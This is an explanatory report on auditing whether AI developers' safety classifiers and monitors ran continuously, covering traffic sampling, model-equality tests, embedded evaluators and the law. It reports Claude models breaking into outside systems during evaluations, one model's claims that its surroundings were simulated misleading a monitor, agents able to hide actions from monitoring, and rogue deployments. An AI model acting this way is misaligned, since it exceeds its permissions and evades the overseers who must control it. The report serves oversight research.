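Chips can be attacked too. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes intercepting data on its way to a server's memory with equipment costing less than $1,000, and extracting keys used to sign attestations. An attacker with those keys could falsely attest that a piece of software was running. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most outsiders lack but a developer or its cloud partner has every day.

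### Sampling traffic from the cable

An auditor who doubts the developer's logs could collect records from the data centre's network. Researchers have drafted designs of this kind for verifying AI agreements between rival states. A device on the cable copies the data going into and out of the model's servers, computes hashes, and sends only the hashes to the auditor, while the developer keeps the data. Later the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data to a sealed computer that both sides have inspected. The computer repeats the original calculation and reports only whether the results agree.

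The developer can't know in advance which exchanges the auditor will pick, and can't change them afterwards without changing their hashes. To check a classifier, the sealed computer could look for a recorded verdict on each exchange and rerun the same version of the classifier. The sampling frame is everything that crosses the cable, including traffic on routes missing from every list of products. A sample of 2,995 exchanges with no lapses would put an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the share of all exchanges crossing the cable in which the safeguard lapsed. The bound doesn't cover cables without a device or data centres the auditor doesn't know about.

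Repeating a calculation can give a slightly different result because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A score close to the threshold may then end up on the other side. Suppose this affects one exchange in 1,000. A sample of 2,995 would then contain about three mismatches even if the classifier ran all year. If the classifier was also off for 0.1 percent of the traffic, the auditor would expect about six mismatches, but rounding alone would produce six or more 8 percent of the time. A dishonest developer could keep its lapses within this margin and blame them on rounding.

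Engineers can prevent most innocent mismatches by making a finished model's calculations reproducible. The auditor and the developer should agree beforehand on how to investigate any remaining mismatch, since it may be hard to agree after an accusation.

### Detecting a changed model from outside

Entries in a classifier's log include a version number, which an auditor may want to confirm without access to the developer's systems. Several groups have studied the closely related question of whether a company is running the language model it advertises. The auditor sends the same prompts to the company's service and to a trusted copy of the advertised model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model.

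In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers from 31 services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Answers from 11 of the services differed detectably. With about ten answers to each prompt, their test caught a typical alteration 77 percent of the time. A difference doesn't prove bad faith, because a company may have compressed the model to save memory or made an error setting it up.

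In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues found that tests using only the text of a model's answers were unreliable when a company made small changes to the model or swapped in another model for only some requests. Tests work better when they use more information. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues compared a service's output with that of a trusted copy that used the same random numbers, and could identify a heavily compressed model almost perfectly from about 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text.

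For a blocking classifier, the auditor usually sees only whether it blocked a request. Prompts near the blocking threshold are more informative than obvious cases, which most versions of the classifier will treat the same way. If the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, one changed verdict shows that something has changed. If verdicts near the threshold vary, the auditor can compare rates. Suppose the classifier blocks 250 of 500 borderline prompts in January and 200 of 500 similar ones in June. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 700 times. If the log shows the same version and settings in both months, the auditor has good reason to doubt the log.

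These tests are still checks at particular moments, so the auditor should send the prompts at random times.

### Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts

A developer that has kept its records can search all of them after a problem comes to light. Anthropic found the three break-ins it reported in July 2026 this way. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and had identified all three break-ins by the day after the review started.

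That review relied on an AI agent to find the relevant material, and the agent missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while preparing files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, in January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* dates the disclosure to 9 September.

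Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, as well as transcripts from training environments, agents started by other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

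The four incidents involved seven runs, so a random sample of 1 percent of the transcripts would have had only a 7 percent chance of including any of them. Anthropic's scan covered everything on the list, but it could still have missed things at several points.

The list included many, but not all, of the evaluations unrelated to hacking. Claude never reviewed the nearly 472 million transcripts that the first stage did not flag. If a model reached the internet in a way that left no recognisable sign in the transcript, the scan would have missed it. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would not settle whether the scan missed any cases, since more than 470,000 transcripts could be bad even if a sample of 2,995 were all clean.

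Four known cases are also too few to show how reliably the two stages together recognise an incident. The scan found all four, but a scan that catches only 47 percent of incidents would do that one time in twenty. The evidence is probably weaker than this suggests, because the scan's designers already knew about those cases. A better test is to plant realistic transcripts of invented incidents without telling the people who run the scan. If 59 are planted and the scan finds them all, we can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 95 percent of similar incidents.

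Another risk of using Claude to review Claude is that the reviewer may accept the model's excuses. Anthropic found this when it tested one of its regular monitors, also a Claude model, on the known incidents. During its break-in, Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read this reasoning, and about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript. The big scan did find this incident, but a reviewer that accepts such excuses may overlook others. People make such mistakes too. In a separate review of training environments, Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms.

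The scan makes it unlikely that Anthropic's models often broke into outside systems during the tests it covered, but it is weaker evidence that there wasn't one more incident. METR's investigation should help, because its agreement gives it access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

Another limitation is that the scan was designed to find internet access, not lapsed safeguards. To find lapses of a blocking classifier, a developer would match every saved answer to a recorded verdict. Where verdicts are missing, the developer could rerun the classifier on the saved exchanges and count the answers it would have blocked, to see what harm the lapse might have allowed.

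### Keeping evidence without keeping conversations

Reviews of this kind require the developer to keep what users write, and users have good reasons to object. Many discuss their health, their clients or unpublished work, and a large archive is also a target for thieves. An auditor can check whether a classifier was running without reading most of these conversations. For that check, the log needs to include only each request's number, time and route, along with the classifier's version and verdict.

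The developer can add a hash of the conversation to the log, so that an auditor can later confirm that a saved copy is genuine. The developer should mix a random number into each hash and keep that number secret. Otherwise, anyone with the log could guess a short request, compute its hash and see whether it matches.

Checking whether the classifier's verdicts were right does require the text of at least a sample of requests. If a developer deletes conversations after 30 days, an auditor who comes once a year can reread only about 8 percent of them. The auditor could instead have a program draw 250 requests at random each month and ask the developer to keep only those, which would provide 3,000 requests from across the year. A sealed computer could then examine them and report only how many the classifier had misjudged.

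Some customers don't allow even that. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new Anthropic system for businesses that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. On a route where the developer keeps no conversations, an auditor can have a second program check a random sample of requests as they arrive and keep only the results. If the monitoring lapses, nobody can go back and reread the old conversations the way Anthropic did for its human-feedback platforms, so numbered records and heartbeats matter most on these routes.

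## What audits of AI developers can establish about their safeguards

To use these methods, an auditor needs the developer's logs, a full list of its routes and permission to test without warning. Outside assessors usually get much less. Most have tested a model through a programming interface before its release, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Such a test can show what a model does and how well a filter resists attack, but not whether the filter was running on another route three months later. During 2026 some developers also let outsiders examine their internal systems. These arrangements serve purposes other than testing whether a safeguard runs continuously, but they show how much access an auditor can now expect.

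### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit can justify. They range from the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. The last column of the table is an inference from the access auditors have at each level.

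| Level | Duration | Typical access | Would it find a lapse that ended before the auditors looked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through a programming interface, with classifiers on or off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Only if a document mentions it |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews with staff | If the lapse falls in a sample |
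| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, detailed logs, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Probably, unless someone conceals it very well |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Yes, unless the evasion is entirely new |

At AAL-2, auditors confirm that the system they examine is the one in use, and they compare written policies with what staff actually do. But they typically receive logs from training and testing, so an auditor of a blocking classifier would have to ask for logs of live traffic as well. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-2 audit can't detect problems in systems outside the sample. The auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative, but Anthropic's human-feedback platforms were not representative.

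Two of the errors that Brundage and colleagues describe could easily hide a lapse. In "portfolio blindness", auditors find the best-known product in good order and assume the same of the whole company. In "configuration drift", they test one configuration, and later someone installs a different classifier or changes the routing for some users. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and want the finding to expire automatically when one no longer holds. For example, an opinion on a classifier could expire when the developer opens a new route.

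Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier model developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

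These levels describe audits of a whole company. To check a claim about a single classifier, an auditor could get AAL-3's continuous logs for that classifier alone, which is a much smaller request.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest thing so far to a periodic audit of several developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used and monitored AI. Some of this information came from a questionnaire, and OpenAI updated some of its answers in June for an evaluation of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to METR (2026). METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not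 make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

The assessment covered 29 days, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. A two-week monitor outage at a random point in the year has about a 12 percent chance of overlapping a window of that length. METR tentatively plans a second round in late 2026, which would roughly double that chance.

An audit that relies on a questionnaire may miss even a lapse within its window, because staff can only report what they know. Anthropic's biology classifiers were off on its human-feedback platforms throughout METR's 29 days, and Anthropic had overlooked those platforms in its own February risk report. Staff who answered honestly about classifier coverage would probably have been wrong. This is no criticism of METR, which was studying internal agents rather than those classifiers, but an auditor checking that safeguards ran continuously would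 need more than answers from staff.

The companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR reports that the redactions it did not mention were not important to those conclusions. The companies could also withdraw without public notice until they had approved the information METR would disclose. They saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

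The right to withdraw silently seriously weakens an audit as evidence of how common lapses are. Suppose eight developers enter an audit, two discover a serious lapse, and both withdraw. The report then describes six developers with no serious lapses, and readers cannot know about the other two. An audit of whether a safeguard ran continuously should name the participants at the start and report any withdrawal, for the same reason that it should count missing records as failures. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

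### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get much the same access as an employee to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. Charnock and colleagues describe the first one, which took place in March 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about.

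From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a way agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They assessed the system as it was on and before 21 July, though OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. Like an accountant's report on a single date, the review is good evidence about the system in July but very little about whether it was running in September.

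Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously and to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They recommend starting with three subjects: the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend. Evaluators would check whether the monitoring covers the agent activity that matters, so they could find a lapse in it. The three subjects do not include filters on customers' traffic, though the paper recommends extending assessments to other areas later.

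Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face incident by testing a finished model, because the problem arose earlier in development. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover all deployments. It therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It also wants the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency".

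### OpenAI's November agreements

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to employees'. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations that receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Subject | Extent | A notable restriction |
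|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment after training | Six weeks from early December | No published results about models in internal use only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a planned second review of monitors | One training run at first | Narrower than METR had proposed |
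| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Selected research problems | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these assessments covers a blocking classifier on customers' traffic, so a lapse in one would be discovered only by luck. METR's second review of the monitors is the most relevant, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it and METR have only preliminarily agreed to that review.

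Apollo will assess the claim that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". This is also a claim about a whole period, and part of the evidence for it is what OpenAI's monitors flagged. But OpenAI's monitor did not cover the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, so Apollo needs to know how much internal work the monitors covered. If they covered 90 percent and flagged nothing, the claim remains untested for the other 10 percent.

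Several researchers think the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with other employees who approach it. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

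These restrictions matter a great deal when an auditor is looking for unlisted routes. An engineer who set up a platform for contractors two years ago may know about one, but OpenAI is unlikely to put that engineer on a list if nobody remembers the platform. A chance remark over lunch could save the auditor weeks of searching.

### What the law requires

Illinois has the most specific legal requirement. Its SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess whether their measures against catastrophic risks are effective. From 2028 they must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. This wording sets how often an audit takes place, but not how many days of operation the auditor has to examine or what evidence is sufficient. An auditor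 could read the framework, interview staff and test the classifier once a year. Anyone who wants more should ask for an audit that covers a stated period, as an accountant's Type 2 report does.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluations test the model, and a filter could lapse on one route the day after a test without changing its result.

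The 2025 versions of two California bills dealt mainly with who checks AI systems. SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify the systems, and AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency. These rules could help a regulator find competent auditors, but the auditors would still need to know which period to cover.

In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that under the accord it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", and that its November agreements support this commitment. These agreements, which last six weeks and four months, show how OpenAI has begun to carry out the commitment.

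### An audit programme for six routes

Suppose a developer claims that its biological blocking classifier ran on all traffic throughout 2027, apart from approved exemptions. An auditor could test this claim with existing methods. The figures in this example are invented, except those that follow from the statistics.

Before the year begins, the auditor and the developer write down which models the claim covers, which parts of a request the classifier should read, and who is exempt. The auditor then independently lists the routes by which requests reach the models, starting from the servers that run them and tracing every gateway and kind of account that sends them requests. Suppose the auditor finds six routes: the public app, the programming interface, a cloud partner, a contractor platform, internal use and evaluations. If the developer's own list has only five, the auditor has found an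 important omission before sending any tests. The auditor repeats the search every month so that new routes are checked from the month they open.

Every day, a program compares the requests the servers answered against those the classifier processed. It also checks the account behind each exempt request against the list of approvals. These checks should find accidental lapses quickly, but they depend on records the developer keeps.

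The auditor therefore also sends probes, which are test requests that the classifier should block, at random times and through ordinary accounts. To show with 95 percent confidence that the classifier lapsed on one route for at most 1 percent of the year, the auditor needs 299 probes, all of them blocked, because 0.99^299 is just under 5 percent. That is about one probe every 29 hours for one route, or 1,794 probes a year for six. One percent of a year is about 88 hours, so this bound is much looser than the one from the reconciliation, but it provides evidence even if the developer's records are wrong.

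The chance that at least one of the six bounds is wrong can be as high as 26 percent, so they do not hold jointly at 95 percent. An auditor who wants all six to hold together at that level can send 477 probes per route, or 2,862 in all. If the auditor needs only a single statement about all the routes, and decides beforehand to make it only if every probe is clean, 299 probes per route are enough. This is because a route that is off more than 1 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of passing, regardless of how the other routes perform.

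If one of the 299 probes fails, the bound for that route rises to about 1.6 percent. The claim that the classifier ran on all traffic is then false, unless the classifier processed the probe and misclassified it.

Getting ordinary accounts may be the hardest part. If the developer bans each account after ten probes, the auditor needs 30 accounts per route. On the contractor platform, someone working for the auditor would have to join through a vendor in the usual way. For internal use and evaluations, a senior manager would have to create staff accounts without telling the team that runs the classifier. Otherwise, the developer could pass the audit because its probes were recognisable, even if the classifier wasn't reading customers' requests.

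The auditor also compares the change log with fingerprints of the running system and retests every route after each change that could affect the classifier. With 40 such changes, that makes 246 scheduled tests, including an initial test of each route.

Suppose the servers answered 100 billion requests in the year. The classifier read 99.931 billion, and 40 million had an approved exemption, which leaves 29 million. The gateway's records show that 10 million of these went through unread because the classifier was overloaded. The other 19 million have no record either way, and the auditor counts them as failures too. None of the 1,794 probes found a lapse, which would happen about 60 percent of the time if lapses affected 0.029 percent of the requests on every route.

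### A conclusion the auditor could sign

With these results, the auditor could sign the following opinion:

> The developer's statement that its biological classifier ran on all traffic in 2027, apart from approved exemptions, is incorrect. The classifier did not read 10 million requests that it should have read. For another 19 million, we could not establish whether it did, and we count these as unread. According to the records of the six routes we identified, it read at least 99.97 percent of the requests it should have read. We also sent 299 test requests at random times on each route, and the classifier stopped them all. For each route separately, we can rule out at 95 percent confidence that the classifier was off for more than 1 percent of the year, provided that the developer's staff and systems could not recognise our requests. We did not assess how hard the classifier is to evade.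 Our opinion does not cover requests that bypassed the servers we examined, or any time after 31 December 2027.

The contract should require anyone who quotes the opinion to quote its first paragraph in full. Otherwise, the developer might announce only that an independent auditor sent 1,794 tests and found no failures, which would be true but would leave out the 10 million unread requests.

If the reconciliation had left no requests unaccounted for, the auditor could have written that the classifier ran on every non-exempt request in the records. The opinion should still name the records, because its accuracy depends on theirs. The auditor should not write only "we found no evidence of a lapse", since someone who had made a single check could write the same. Readers need the number of probes and the bound to judge how large a lapse the auditor could have missed.

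Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If the developer refuses access to one of the six routes without such justification, the auditor should report that the classifier may have been off on that route all year, rather than drop the route without disclosing it.

### Payment and independence

A developer that pays its auditor can hire a different one after a bad report. Some evaluators avoid this by refusing payment. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices and workspace. Apollo Research doesn't let staff evaluate companies in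 which they have a financial interest.

An evaluator that refuses payment still isn't fully independent, because it needs the company to let it in again. METR writes that it relies on good working relationships with companies, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but an evaluator that depends on goodwill may come to consider more claims weak. A legal duty to admit auditors, like the one in Illinois, reduces this pressure, especially if the company can't choose a more lenient auditor the next year. Brundage and colleagues propose that at AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company should fund the audit.

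OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team, which Transluce says lets OpenAI screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of it. Some vetting is reasonable for people who will see a company's most valuable secrets, but a company could also use it to keep out the most persistent investigators. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give evaluators a specific reason whenever they withhold information. The same rule could apply when developers reject a member of the evaluation team.

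An audit that mostly counts requests is less exposed to these pressures than one that judges a model's intentions. If one auditor counts 29 million requests as unread, a second auditor with the same records and the same rule for missing entries should get the same number.

### Secrecy and publication

AI companies worry that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, separating them from unrelated work and limiting what they can take away. Apollo Research argues that a third party can examine confidential material and publish only its conclusion. Both approaches seem adequate for auditing a classifier, since the public needs to know whether the classifier ran, not how it works.

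Evaluators also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) mentions test questions that lose their value if a developer sees them in advance. In a classifier audit, the secrets are the schedule of probes and the accounts that send them. At OpenAI last summer, the METR and Redwood researchers worked with an escort and on OpenAI-issued devices. Those conditions may be acceptable for reading logs, but the auditor should send the probes off-site from its own computers.

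Developers have had varying degrees of control over what auditors publish. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. For the summer review of its monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The November terms give OpenAI less control. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

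*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible while a classifier is still down, because publishing the lapse would tell attackers which weakness to exploit. That reason for delay no longer applies once the developer has restored the classifier.

A ban on publishing anything about internal models, like the one in Transluce's agreement, would be a serious problem for the programme above. If it applied to whole routes, it could remove internal use and evaluations from the auditor's published opinion. The auditor would then have to state that the opinion covers four of the six routes. The essential figures are the period, the number of routes, the share of requests counted as unread, and the results of the probes, and they reveal little about how a classifier works.

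### Capacity and cost

Only a few people have done this kind of work. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, calling the results "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". According to Charnock and colleagues, the team also couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to relevant infrastructure data.

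Checking whether a classifier ran takes less judgement than working out why an agent attacked another company. An ordinary program can match identifiers and send probes, which avoids the risk of overconfident judgements. But finding the routes takes engineers who understand the developer's systems and have time to investigate anything unusual. Annual audits in Illinois will increase demand for these engineers, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations share specialists through subcontracts and consortia.

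Whether continuous access is worth the cost depends on how long a lapse would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose an annual audit costs $500,000 and continuous access costs $3 million a year. Suppose also that a faulty setting disconnects the classifier from a route once every five years on average, and nobody finds out until an auditor looks. With an annual audit, each lapse lasts six months on average, which amounts to about 36 lapsed days per year. If an auditor with continuous access looks every week, lapses total less than one day per year. The extra $2.5 million a year therefore prevents about 36 lapsed days, at roughly $70,000 per day.

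That may be worthwhile for a safeguard against biological weapons on a contractor platform with tens of thousands of poorly vetted users, but probably not on a route that twenty trusted employees use. Most of the benefit comes from matching the counts every week, which a program can do without anyone based in the developer's offices. A developer could therefore give an outside auditor a permanent feed of the counts from every route, and pay for longer visits mainly to search for routes that the feed leaves out.
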